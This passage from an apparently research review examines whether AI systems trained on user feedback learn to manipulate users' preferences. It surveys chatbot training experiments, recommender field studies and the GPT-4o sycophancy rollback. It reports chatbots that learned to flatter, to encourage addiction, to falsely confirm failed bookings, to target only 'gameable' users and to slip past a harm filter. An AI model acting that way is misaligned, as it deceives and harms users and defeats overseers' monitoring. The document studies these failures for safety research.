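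Kanwal and Tran leave open the values of $B$ and $\delta_{\max}$, the distance measure and the baseline. They suggest that the right baseline depends on context and might be a human tutor for an educational system. They also say that a baseline of no intervention is not enough where people's existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination. Enforcing any budget would require estimating the gap. A learned simulator as optimistic as the one in the penalty experiment might let through policies that exceed the budget.

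The proposal comes without an experiment, and the closest tests with language models limit things other than preference shifts. In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) penalized changes in beliefs. A language model played a seller trying to persuade a buyer, also a language model, to come to a house showing. The penalty depended on how much further from the truth the buyer's beliefs about the house were after the conversation than before it.

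On this measure, the trained seller scored 0.11 and a standard instruction-tuned version of the same model scored 0.49. On the sales task, the trained seller scored 0.40 and the standard version 0.53. As with the recommender penalty, the main result is measured by the same quantity that training minimized. But Abdulhai and colleagues also compared the measure with human ratings of 60 dialogues and found a correlation of 0.79. A measure of how much beliefs had changed in any direction had a correlation of 0.74 with the ratings.

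This penalty uses the truth about the house as its baseline, so it doesn't require simulating an alternative history, and the seller can correct a buyer's mistake without being penalized. Preferences have no equivalent baseline, except where they rest on factual errors.

*Safety as a Budget* (2026) applies an actual budget, though to harmful outputs from models that process images and text. During training, the penalty's weight rises while harm exceeds the budget and falls otherwise. With a budget of 0.10, the weight climbed to 2.0, then settled at about 1.4. Fixing the weight at 2.0 reduced harm about as much as using the budget, but fixing it at 1.42 reduced harm no more than training without a budget.

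Designers would have had trouble guessing the right weight in advance, as with the recommender penalty, where equal weights were too low to change the click planner's behaviour. They could instead set a budget for induced shifts and adjust the weight during training to meet it. But induced shifts are harder to measure than harmful answers, which a judge can label by reading them, because measuring a shift requires an estimate of what the person would have come to want without the system.

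## Training experiments with language models that learn from user feedback

Experiments that train language models on user feedback have mostly measured harmful answers instead of preference shifts, because a judge can label a harmful answer by reading it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024, revised 2025), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained chatbots on the reactions of simulated users. The chatbots learned to encourage addictions and to report bookings that had never gone through. In one experiment, a chatbot gave harmful advice to the 2% of users who would reward it and behaved well with the rest.

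### Training on simulated approval

The researchers started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that had already had safety training. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, each played by another language model that also rated the replies from 1 to 10. The best-rated sixteenth of the conversations counted as thumbs up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs down. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which trains on separate good and bad examples, then made replies like the good ones more likely and replies like the bad ones less likely. The updated model talked to new simulated users in the next round, and training continued until the ratings stopped rising.

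The four environments differ in what earns a high rating:

| Environment | Scored replies | What the simulated user rates highly | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | 1 | Support for a harmful habit | Encourage the habit |
| Booking assistance | 2 | A booking without errors | Report a failed booking as successful, or raise doubts about the trip |
| Action advice | 2 | Replies that feel good, especially after an enjoyable risk | Play down the dangers so that the user acts |
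| Political questions | 1 | Agreement with the user's ideology | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Before training, the model behaved well except in some cases of action advice. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in all four environments and became more extreme as training went on. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem was thinking of selling medication from her workplace to pay for lottery tickets. The trained model called the plan clever and advised her to keep an eye on the inventory. The same pattern appeared in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

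### Two users in a hundred

In those runs every user was "gameable", the researchers' word for someone whose approval a system can win by harmful means. This is implausible for people seeking therapy, many of whom would value honest advice, so the researchers mixed gameable users with non-gameable ones. A gameable user with a spending problem wants the chatbot to affirm overspending, while a non-gameable one wants it to advise against it. The chatbot receives notes on each user, including character traits that suggest gullibility or independence.

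When only 2% of users were gameable, the trained model encouraged harmful behaviour in those users and gave the others appropriate advice. In one example, the researchers gave it the same message from a man called Mateo, who had yelled at his sous chef and snapped at his wife, with two different sets of notes about him. When the notes described him as independent, the model praised his courage and offered to explore the causes of his anger, but when they described him as gullible, it blamed his staff and family and told him that his wife should be more submissive.

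In a post with the same title, the researchers add that the amount of harm to gameable users hardly depended on how many there were. A simple calculation suggests why. Suppose that encouraging a gameable user raises the rating by $g$ and that encouraging anyone else lowers it by $\ell$. Let $q$ be the probability that a user is gameable, given everything in the prompt. Encouragement raises the expected rating when

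$$qg>(1-q)\,\ell .$$

If the prompt contains no clue about which users are gameable, $q$ is 0.02 for everyone, and encouragement raises expected reward only if $g$ is more than 49 times $\ell$. When character traits separate the two groups perfectly, $q$ is 1 for gameable users and 0 for the rest, so encouraging the gameable users raises expected reward however few they are. The model still needs enough examples of gameable users to learn the pattern, and the post suggests that the number of these examples matters more than their share of the data.

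The way the researchers select examples may help too. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) describes the selection as the ten best and ten worst of 160 conversations, which lets even an unlikely strategy enter training if it scores well. If 2% of users are gameable, about three of the 160 conversations involve them. If the replies in all three get top ratings, those users supply nearly a third of the examples that the model learns to imitate.

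The result bears on the defence from small error. Suppose that 2% of users give a 9 to encouragement that deserves a 1, and that everyone else rates correctly. Even after the model has learned to encourage all of those users, the ratings it receives are wrong by only 0.16 points on average, though they are wrong by 8 points for the users it encourages. The average error is small because these users are rare, but optimization still leads the model to encourage them. Similarly, if a system could gain by changing the preferences of only a few people, the average shift across all users could be small.

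### When the model cannot tell users apart

In follow-up runs, Williams and colleagues made half the users gameable and varied the clues that identified them. In one version, the only clue was the user's favourite colour, which was red for gameable users and blue for the others. The model learned this pattern faster than it had learned to use gullibility, perhaps because describing someone as gullible made it more cautious at first. In another version, the opening messages and notes were the same for both groups, so the model could tell them apart only from the rest of the conversation. In that version, it behaved harmfully in 75% of its conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others.

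If the clues are weaker still, training may change how the model treats everyone. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to be empathetic, rewarding it based on simulated users' emotional state at the end of a conversation. Some users privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. The researchers varied the share of these users from 0 to 50% and kept the rest of the training the same. They then tested the model on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were at fault in a conflict, using the community's verdict as the correct answer.

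The original model told 34% of the at-fault posters that they were not in the wrong. This figure rose by three to four percentage points for every ten-point increase in the share of validation-seekers in training. It stayed at 34 to 36% after training without any validation-seekers, so reinforcement learning on users' emotions was not enough to cause the increase. After training with validation-seekers, the model still distinguished at-fault posters from the others as well as before, but it was more likely to side with both groups.

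Asking the model for honesty did not measurably reduce the rise in endorsement of at-fault posters. Across the runs with 24.6% and 50% validation-seekers, endorsement rose by 11 percentage points when these posters asked the model to tell them if they were wrong, and by 13 points when they made no request. When users' goals were visible during training, the model mostly learned to treat posters differently according to their goals. It endorsed at least 96% of posters who stated that they wanted validation, whether or not they were at fault, and became stricter with at-fault posters who had other goals.

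The inequality for Mateo's case also helps to explain this result. When 24.6% of users seek validation, the default in the training environment Zhang and colleagues used, a model that can't tell which users they are gains by endorsing everyone if each of the other users loses less than about a third of what each validation-seeker gains. The model rarely challenged the other users, so the conversations gave little evidence that they lost much by being endorsed. The inequality predicts a sudden switch, whereas the researchers found a gradual rise, but real messages vary in how much they reveal about the user and in how much the user would mind being endorsed.

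### Exploiting a weakness or changing a preference

In therapy talk, the stationarity assumption holds by design. The overspender's wish for approval is written into a prompt, so nothing the chatbot writes can change it. The same is true of the political user's ideology and the private goals in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues. Training revealed an existing gap between what users rate highly and what is good for them.

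Similarly, a user who receives a false booking confirmation still wants a table at the restaurant but wrongly believes one is booked. When the model instead asks whether the user really wants to travel in such bad weather, it is trying to change the user's plan. The researchers measured how often the model tried this, but did not test whether users lost interest in the trip.

The distinction matters for choosing a remedy. A frozen preference model can remove the gain from changing preferences, but a frozen model of the overspender's ratings would still reward flattery. To fix that, designers would need better evidence of what is good for the user, such as a financial adviser's judgment, but that evidence alone would not stop a system from gaining by changing preferences.

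Williams and colleagues make much the same distinction. They call what they observed "feedback gaming" and reserve "tampering" for deeper and more lasting changes, such as changes in preferences or values. They add that either description fits the mathematics.

Action advice comes closest to changing preferences. A user is unsure whether to try something risky, such as gambling or skipping a prescribed medicine. After the chatbot's first reply, GPT-4o-mini estimates how likely the user is to go ahead, and the program draws the outcome at random. If the user acts, a new instruction says that the experience was a good one. The user tells the chatbot about it, the chatbot replies again, and the user, now in a better mood, tends to give a higher rating. Because the whole conversation becomes a good example, training also credits the first reply for ratings that came after the action. The path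 is

$$\text{first reply}\to\text{action}\to\text{mood}\to\text{second rating}.$$

The decision model of Carroll and colleagues includes emotions in preferences, so this counts as an induced shift, and the second rating is live feedback from the person after that shift. Training made users much more likely to take the harmful action. This is evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a language model to get better feedback by changing the person's later state, even when doing so conflicts with the model's safety training.

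The experiment is weaker evidence about lasting preferences. The experimenters made the risky action always feel good, which they admit is unrealistic, and they didn't ask the simulated users whether they wanted to gamble more than before. The second rating may also be higher because a user who has just reported a wonderful evening is easy to please. A control run could score the second reply as if the user had not acted, as a path-specific objective would. If the model then stopped encouraging risks, the gain from encouraging them must have come through the action and its effects on the user.

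The experiment also leaves out the hardest part of the click planner's strategy, which is to accept lower scores for a while in order to build a new taste. Harmful encouragement brings positive feedback immediately in therapy talk and within two replies in action advice, where the user may well enjoy the first reply too. So, unlike Kasirzadeh and Evans's recommender, the chatbots did not have to find a plan that lowers scores at first.

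No user returns for a second conversation in these experiments. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 130,000 opening situations, and the researchers never used one twice in the same run. If a conversation changed what a user wanted, the change could affect that user's ratings only within that conversation. When developers retrain a real chatbot on ratings from returning users, such a change can also affect the users' later ratings and, through them, the retrained model.

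### Safety data and filters

Williams and colleagues tried two ways to prevent the harmful behaviour. One was to mix standard safety data into every round of training, which made little difference even when safety data was as much as 75% of the total.

Adding safety data to the training of a therapy-talk model improved its scores on standard tests, although it still encouraged harmful habits. On two tests of sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and one of toxic language, where lower is better, it scored 0.06, 0.24 and 0.04, compared with 0.14, 0.31 and 0.12 for the original model. The model trained with 2% gameable users scored 0.13, 0.30 and 0.10, almost the same as the original, because the tests contain no gameable users and so never trigger the harmful behaviour. Zhang and colleagues similarly found that scores on standard sycophancy and empathy tests hardly changed while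 endorsement of at-fault posters rose by 6 to 25 percentage points.

The other remedy was to have GPT-4o-mini filter out conversations it judged harmful before the model could learn from them. The researchers tried several versions, including one with a long list of principles and one that used the rejected conversations as bad examples. The filters often reduced harm, but no version was clearly best.

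They failed in two different ways. In therapy talk, the filter recognized most harmful replies, and by the end of training it was rejecting almost all of the model's conversations. The model had learned the behaviour from the milder conversations that the filter let through. The post suggests that slightly indulgent replies got higher ratings than strict ones, and that the model generalized from this difference to replies far more harmful than any it had trained on. The same filter would have blocked most of these replies if it had checked them before users saw them.

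In booking assistance, the filter stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead. The filter often missed this, even though its input included the failed bookings and its instructions described hiding such errors as deception. A preference shift built up over many harmless-looking replies would be even harder to catch by reading one conversation at a time.

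Safety training before the feedback stage may help more than safety data added during it. Eshuijs and colleagues adapted three of the environments, made half the users gameable and trained 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Their training method, GRPO, compares several replies to the same prompt, so it can reinforce only what the model already tends to write for that user. In therapy talk, larger models exploited gameable users less (a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and exploitation). Two 7-billion-parameter models without safety training exploited these users about as much as the smallest chatbots did, which suggests that safety training, rather than size, reduced the exploitation.

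In action advice (+0.81) and political questions (+0.72), larger models were more exploitative, the reverse of the pattern in therapy talk. Larger models seemed to respond with more care when the prompt gave them a therapist's role and described the user as vulnerable, but they were also better at picking up a validation-seeking tone and exploiting it. When the researchers gave the action-advice chatbot the role of therapist, the link between size and exploitation disappeared. It came close to the therapy-talk pattern only after they also stated users' vulnerability explicitly and removed the clues in the users' writing style. It is not clear whether either pattern extends to today's largest models.

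### Short conversations and later ratings

When developers score a chatbot's replies one at a time, training does not reward a reply for changing a user's preferences in ways that raise only the scores of later replies. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) is an example with real users. The paper uses "love reactions" from a deployed product to train a model that predicts whether a reply will get one, then trains a chatbot to raise that prediction along with scores for helpfulness and safety. A reply that made a user fonder of the chatbot the following week would not score higher for doing so.

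One-step scoring can still reward a model for influencing the user within a single reply. Flattery and false reports can raise a rating immediately, and a reply can change a person's views before she rates it. Selecting among versions of a chatbot over several months can also reward slower effects, as it can with feeds.

Training on longer conversations has so far increased harmful behaviour less than theory would suggest. In exploratory runs, Williams and colleagues saw no significant increase when conversations had up to ten steps rather than one or two. Training also became unstable, which they attribute to their optimization method. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether longer conversations contain a larger incentive to shift preferences, but it suggests that in 2024 a simple method could not readily exploit one.

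Other researchers see the short horizon as a defect to fix. *Dialogue Model Optimization via Agent Game and Adaptive Tree-based GRPO* (2026) criticizes existing methods for discarding remarks that bring little immediate reward but might reveal a user's deeper interests. A method that fixed this would make chatbots better at getting to know people, but also better at finding plans that sacrifice approval now to make the user easier to please later, unless the objective distinguished between the two.

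*World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) presents a simulator that predicts how a user will respond to an item given the user's history. In a ten-turn test, a policy trained with the simulator collected more reward than one that imitated past behaviour. The test measured total engagement, which could rise because the policy served existing tastes better or because it moved the simulated user towards histories that predict more engagement.

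Designers can also keep conversations short and ask for the rating later. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained shopping assistants on simulated customers' comparisons. When customers judged the assistant right after the conversation, their satisfaction rose during training while the real value of their purchases fell below zero, which is worse than buying nothing. One trained assistant falsely said that two products had the 8K resolution a customer required. When customers saw a simulated outcome of their purchase before judging the assistant, both satisfaction and real value rose.

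Delaying the rating works against false reports because the outcome exposes them, but it does not protect the customer's preferences. Liang and colleagues define a customer's utility by one fixed set of preferences. If owning a product changed what the customer wanted, a later rating would reflect the new preferences, so the delay would give a shift in preferences more time to raise the rating.

None of these training experiments compares what users say they want before and after talking to the trained model. Researchers could easily add such questions to a simulation, but the accuracy of the answers would depend on how well language models predict changes in people. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem et al., 2026) measured how people's beliefs shifted in 1,035 conversations with language models, some of which had hidden incentives to steer them. Leading models' predictions of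 these shifts correlated with the real ones at only about 0.3 to 0.5, which accounts for at most a quarter of the variation. Some models consistently predicted too much change and others too little. A chatbot trained on simulated users who change too easily could learn tactics that hardly affect real people, while training on users who change too little could make an effective tactic seem not worth using.

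## People and deployed systems: how far preferences are moved

How easily simulated users change depends on their designers or on the language models that play them. Experiments on people can measure how far recommendations and conversations move real preferences. But a deployed system has an incentive to influence preferences only if its objective rewards the changes it can cause. Most of the experiments measure influence without testing how much it helps the system meet its objective, and companies that describe their systems' objectives rarely report how much their users changed.

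### The same fifty comics in two orders

In *A Field Test of Bandit Algorithms for Recommendations*, Leqi, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tested the stationarity assumption by having paid online workers read the same 50 comics in different orders. The comics came from five series, ten from each, and the workers rated each comic from 1 to 9. For 40 workers, the series alternated. Another 38 read all ten comics from one series before starting the next. If people's enjoyment of a series did not depend on what they had already read, its average rating would be the same in both groups. The table shows how much higher the ratings were when the series alternated.

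| Series | All readers | 95% interval | Daily comic readers | Less frequent readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political (liberal) | 0.57 | 0.30 to 0.84 | −0.66 | 1.48 |
| Political (conservative) | 0.45 | 0.16 to 0.74 | −0.69 | 1.27 |
| Family | 0.29 | 0.04 to 0.55 | −0.39 | 0.78 |
| Gag | 0.13 | −0.10 to 0.37 | −0.56 | 0.64 |
| Office | 0.05 | −0.20 to 0.29 | −0.65 | 0.55 |

The researchers randomly assigned the order and used the same comics in each, so the differences are evidence of an induced shift within half an hour. The intervals are probably too narrow, because the researchers resampled single ratings as if one person's ten ratings of a series were independent. The shift may have been only boredom, which would pass by the next day. The researchers also chose comics partly because few people have strong feelings about them, so the same test with music might find a smaller shift.

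Presentation order appears to make almost no difference to the average rating of the office comics, but the average hides opposite effects on two groups of readers. Daily readers rated the comics 0.65 higher when they came in a block, while less frequent readers rated them 0.55 higher when they alternated.

In the same experiment, people who read the alternating sequence gave a total of 316.5 points on average, against 301.6 for those who read the blocks, so a recommender scored by ratings would gain about 5% by choosing the order that kept people interested. This incentive to influence people is small and apparently harmless, since 78% of the alternating group said afterwards that they felt the sequence had captured their preferences well, compared with 63% of the other group.

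### Ratings that follow the prediction

A decade earlier, in *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?*, Adomavicius and colleagues (2013) had studied a more direct influence, the predicted rating that many sites display beside an item. They ran three laboratory experiments on how these predictions affect the ratings people give. In two of them, participants rated television programmes immediately after watching them. People's ratings moved towards the number they had seen, which is known as an anchoring effect. The effect was linear, so a prediction that was off by twice as much moved the rating twice as far.

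Anchoring affects the defence from small estimation error, because it makes predictions look better than they are. Let $x$ be the rating a viewer would give without seeing a prediction, $p$ the prediction on display and $a$ the strength of the anchor. The viewer's rating is then $r=x+a(p-x)$, and the error that the system records is

$$p-r=(1-a)(p-x).$$

If the effect has a strength of 0.3 (an invented value), a viewer who would have given three stars gives 3.3 after seeing a prediction of four. The logged error is 0.7 instead of 1. Some of the system's measured accuracy comes from moving the ratings, and retraining on those ratings preserves part of the mistake.

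People may have changed only how they use the rating scale, since a rating given straight after a programme is weak evidence of what the viewer will choose next week. Still, the bias is hard to remove. A follow-up, *De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems*, tried to correct the ratings afterwards with an algorithm and found this "very problematic", probably because anchoring differs so much between users and between items. It recommends preventing the bias when the ratings are collected. Designers who want to estimate induced shifts from a log face the same difficulty, because the log contains only ratings from people the system has already influenced.

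### Switching a feed's algorithm on and off

Political attitudes are probably harder to move than the rating of a comic. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) measured these attitudes among American users of X in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned each user to either the algorithmic feed, which reorders posts and adds some from accounts the user doesn't follow, or a chronological feed. They paid users to stay on the assigned feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study.

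Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, the algorithm had these effects, measured in standard deviations:

| Outcome | Effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | 0.14 | 0.03 to 0.25 |
| Conservative policy priorities | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.20 |
| Belief that the investigations of Donald Trump were unacceptable | 0.08 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | 0.12 | 0.03 to 0.21 |
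| All policy and news questions combined | 0.12 | 0.04 to 0.21 |

The effect on policy priorities was 4.7 percentage points. The figures include people who ignored their assignment, so the effect on those who complied is probably a little larger. The algorithm had no detectable effect on which party people identified with or on their affective polarization, which is how much more warmly they feel towards their own party than towards the other.

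Switching the algorithm off did not reverse these effects. Among people who had used the algorithmic feed, those who moved to the chronological one held much the same views as those who stayed. The policy priorities of those who moved were 0.9 percentage points more conservative, and the reported p-value implies a 95% interval of roughly −1.2 to 3.1. This interval excludes a fall as large as the 4.7-point rise from switching the algorithm on.

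Gauthier and colleagues attribute part of the asymmetry to the accounts people followed while the algorithm was on. It led them to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was turned off, so the activists' posts still appeared in the chronological feed. Another possible explanation is that people who had been using the chronological feed differed from those who had been using the algorithmic one. Only about a quarter of the participants had been using the chronological feed, which was not X's default.

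If the effects do persist, an experiment that removes a system will miss most of its influence. In a large study of Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election, replacing the algorithmic feed with a chronological one had no detectable effect on political attitudes. Both groups had used the algorithmic feed until the experiment began, so the chronological group was not a baseline of people the algorithm had never influenced. The result therefore doesn't show that feeds leave opinions unchanged, although people often cite it as evidence of that.

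The X experiment is good evidence that a deployed feed can move opinions, but it doesn't establish that X gained anything from moving them. Engagement rose and opinions shifted in the same people. The algorithm promoted conservative posts and demoted posts from traditional media. If it did so because those posts get more clicks from people with their existing opinions, the opinion change was a by-product. The change would have increased engagement only if people used X more because of their new opinions, which the experiment was not designed to test.

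### Small effects, and effects too small to find

In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) looked for a similar effect of video recommendations and did not find one. They built a site resembling YouTube and ran four experiments with 8,883 people. In three, participants watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose up to four more from recommendations. One version of the site mostly recommended videos that shared the slant of the one just watched, while the other offered equal numbers from each side. In the fourth, participants watched a sequence of videos that either stayed equally extreme or became more extreme.

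The slanted recommendations changed what people watched and how long they stayed, but had no detectable polarizing effect on their attitudes. The opening video, which the experimenters assigned, did affect moderates. Sessions averaged only 23 minutes, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, and Liu and colleagues say they can't rule out effects of long exposure or effects on small, vulnerable groups. In an earlier version of the study, *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization* (2023), they also warned that academic experiments can detect only effects above a certain size.

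That limit matters if influence is concentrated in a few people. Suppose the preferences of 2% of viewers shifted by a full standard deviation and nobody else's changed. The average shift would be 0.02 standard deviations. With 9,000 people in two equal groups, the standard error of the difference is also about 0.02, so the experiment would probably not detect the effect. A system that could recognize those viewers could still gain from influencing them, as the chatbots trained by Williams and colleagues did with a few gameable users.

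With more people and more time, researchers have detected effects nearly that small. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) changed the feeds of 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 US election. A browser extension applied one of five alternative rankings to each feed or left it alone. The alternatives included promoting compassionate or curious posts, demoting insults and outrage, and adding news from sources across the political spectrum.

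When pooled, the five rankings reduced an index of affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations, which is statistically significant at the 5% level. The gap between people's feelings towards the two parties narrowed by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. That gap has grown by about 0.6 points a year in the United States over recent decades, and an earlier experiment that re-ranked posts on X for ten days narrowed it by 2.1 points. Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a platform adopted such a ranking, because their extension did not work on phones and gave the people who write posts no reason to adapt.

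These rankings were designed to change how people felt, and they did so only slightly. Time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.20 on Reddit but, more surprisingly, rose by 0.32 minutes a day on X. If X's own ranking already maximized time spent, no alternative would have increased it. X may be optimizing something other than time. But if its objective is close to time spent, its system has missed some achievable gains, and it could well have missed any gains from shifting preferences too.

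Ranking by engagement can have the opposite effect. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) combines a mathematical model with interactive experiments on hundreds of people, in which the rankings changed in response to what participants did. Rewarding engagement made extremism and polarization worse. The cause is a feedback loop between the ranking and its users, and no part of the system has to plan or predict the change in their views.

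### Eight weeks with a persuasive chatbot

One might expect a chatbot to have more influence than a feed, because it can argue with one person at a time and adapt to the replies. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested chatbot persuasion by randomly assigning 3,160 people to three groups. The first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third also used an ordinary chatbot, then had a single conversation in which the chatbot openly tried to persuade them.

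Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a question with two possible answers. The one open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

By a rough calculation, the 95% interval for the smaller figure would extend about 0.085 standard deviations either side of the estimate if the three groups were equal in size and the analysis ignored people's earlier views. The true effect could then be zero or more than three times the estimate. Taking earlier views into account would narrow the interval, but even without that adjustment, its upper end, about 0.12, is only a third of the effect of the open conversation.

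The covert effect depends on how persuasive each argument was and on how often the chatbot had an opening to make one, just as the logged rate of change in the click example combined two numbers. A person who rarely discusses economic policy with a chatbot gets little exposure to its arguments, however good they are. Velez and colleagues therefore conclude that experiments that assign people to openly persuasive conversations probably overstate the danger to democracies, because chatbots can't force people into such conversations.

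Those experiments have found large effects. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found that AI was more persuasive than ordinary people, the winners of a persuasion tournament, and elite debaters, four of them world champions. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, puts the AI's advantage over the debaters and professional canvassers at about 5 points across nearly 20,000 conversations, and reports that it also got people to give more money to charity. But Tadepalli argues that this ability has not carried over to the real world, since every political campaign and intelligence agency has access to it and there is no evidence that it is working outside studies.

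All of these trials measure how much a system can influence people when someone asks it to. Velez and colleagues chose the policy and the direction of the argument, and the chatbot was not rewarded for changing anyone's mind. A new opinion about an economic policy also seems unlikely to make a person rate a chatbot more highly. Growing reliance on the chatbot is a more plausible source of higher scores, because people who depend on it for advice or company will use it more. Even a trial that found almost no political persuasion would not rule this out.

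### What deployed systems are scored on

Stray and colleagues describe the large platforms' algorithms as choosing mainly what they predict will produce views, clicks, watch time and other engagement, and Twitter's published ranking formula fits this description. The algorithms therefore score posts by live feedback or a prediction of it. When the prediction covers only the reaction to the next post, a change in taste that would increase engagement next month does not raise the score.

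Leqi and colleagues cite research on recommenders trained with reinforcement learning, which companies have run on large platforms such as YouTube. These systems model a user's preferences as depending on past recommendations. They use the user's history as the current state and learn which recommendations lead to higher rewards later.

Their designers have therefore dropped the assumption of fixed tastes from the system's forecast, one of the places where it could have protected users. Because the recommender allows for changes in taste, it will predict a user's behaviour better than one that doesn't, but it can also learn that a recommendation increases its reward by changing what the user clicks on afterwards. These deployments are evidence that systems in use have the kind of objective the argument requires. They don't show how much of the reward comes from changed tastes, because engagement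 also rises when a system finds better items for the tastes people already have.

For chatbots, the best-documented case is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released in April 2025 and began to withdraw three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. During reinforcement learning, several reward signals score each response, and their relative weights shape the model's behaviour. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data.

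Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In a hypothetical example, the primary signal lowers the score of a flattering reply by 0.3, and each of two changes raises it by 0.2. Either change alone still leaves the score 0.1 lower, but both together leave it 0.1 higher, so training begins to favour flattery.

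User approval then influenced the decision to release the model. OpenAI had given it to a small number of users and compared their ratings and usage with those for the existing version, with good results. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but no test in the release process measured sycophancy, and the company released the model because users seemed to like it.

This is direct evidence that a major developer put live feedback into a deployed objective, and that doing so probably helped make the model worse in ways users rewarded. It is weaker evidence for the rest of the argument. OpenAI's account of the causes is a judgment about several changes made at once, and the company calls it an early assessment. The account doesn't indicate that anyone's preferences changed. Users may have liked agreement all along, and the new signal may have let training exploit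 that, as in the experiments with simulated user feedback.

The usage data come closer to rewarding a change in preferences. If a version of the model made people more dependent on it during the test, they would use it more, and the extra use would count in its favour. OpenAI acknowledged that its research on emotional reliance was not yet part of its process for releasing models.

OpenAI's first response was to lengthen the horizon. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, it attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. That should help against flattery that people come to regret. But users' satisfaction after three months also reflects any changes the model has made to their preferences by then. If some have come to want constant reassurance, their later ratings will reward a model that provides it. Carroll and colleagues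 found the same trade-off in their decision models.

### Whether small effects mean a weak incentive

These measurements give good reason to doubt that training will lead systems to shift people's preferences. Two of the largest field experiments were designed to change people's attitudes and moved them by about 0.03 standard deviations. Slanted video recommendations had no detectable effect. If systems can barely change people, they can't gain much by it, and training will raise the score in easier ways, such as by improving how well systems learn what people already like.

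The usual reply is that a policy optimized to shift preferences could shift them more than today's policies do, so these experiments can't establish the bound the defence needs, which must hold for every policy. This reply is strong for X's feed, since the study gives no reason to think that anyone optimized the algorithm to move opinions on Ukraine.

The reply is weaker against the covert chatbot, because its designers did want to change people's minds and gave it eight weeks to do so. But they instructed it to use one tactic, and nobody trained it on which remarks worked or rewarded it for bringing up the subject more often. Another policy in the same trial had an effect ten times as large, so judging from the covert result alone would badly underestimate how far these people's views could move in one conversation.

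The sceptic can answer that people have to agree to such a conversation. This does constrain the system, because it loses users if it annoys them. The constraint may rule out many of the policies that would move preferences furthest, but it is unclear how many. People already invite influence when they ask chatbots for personal advice, and a system trained on long conversations could learn to prompt more of those requests.

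Companies can also select for small effects on preferences. The smallest difference a test can reliably detect is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of people in it. A platform that compares two versions on ten million users each can therefore detect effects a hundred times smaller than those detectable in a trial with a thousand people per group. If one version made users slightly fonder of the product, the company could notice the extra use and keep that version without knowing why it had done better. The gain would still have to compete with every other improvement under test, so selection for influence is possible but not necessarily likely.

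The sceptic is probably right about present systems' effect on political opinions, because the average effects are small and no study has found that a company profits from them. There is much less evidence on the preferences that matter most to a system's score, such as a taste for the content that a feed has in good supply or a habit of turning to a chatbot first. Researchers have mostly measured attitudes chosen for their importance to society, and changing those would rarely raise the score most.

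A platform could measure the influence incentive directly by randomly assigning some users to a recommender trained on live feedback over a long horizon and others to one scored by a frozen preference model. After several months, it would give everyone the same feed. Higher engagement in the first group before the switch could come from better recommendations, but higher engagement with the common feed would mean that the users had changed in a way that raised the score. The platform would need to try several common feeds because the choice would affect the result. For example, a user who had become interested in chess would show little engagement with a feed that had no chess.
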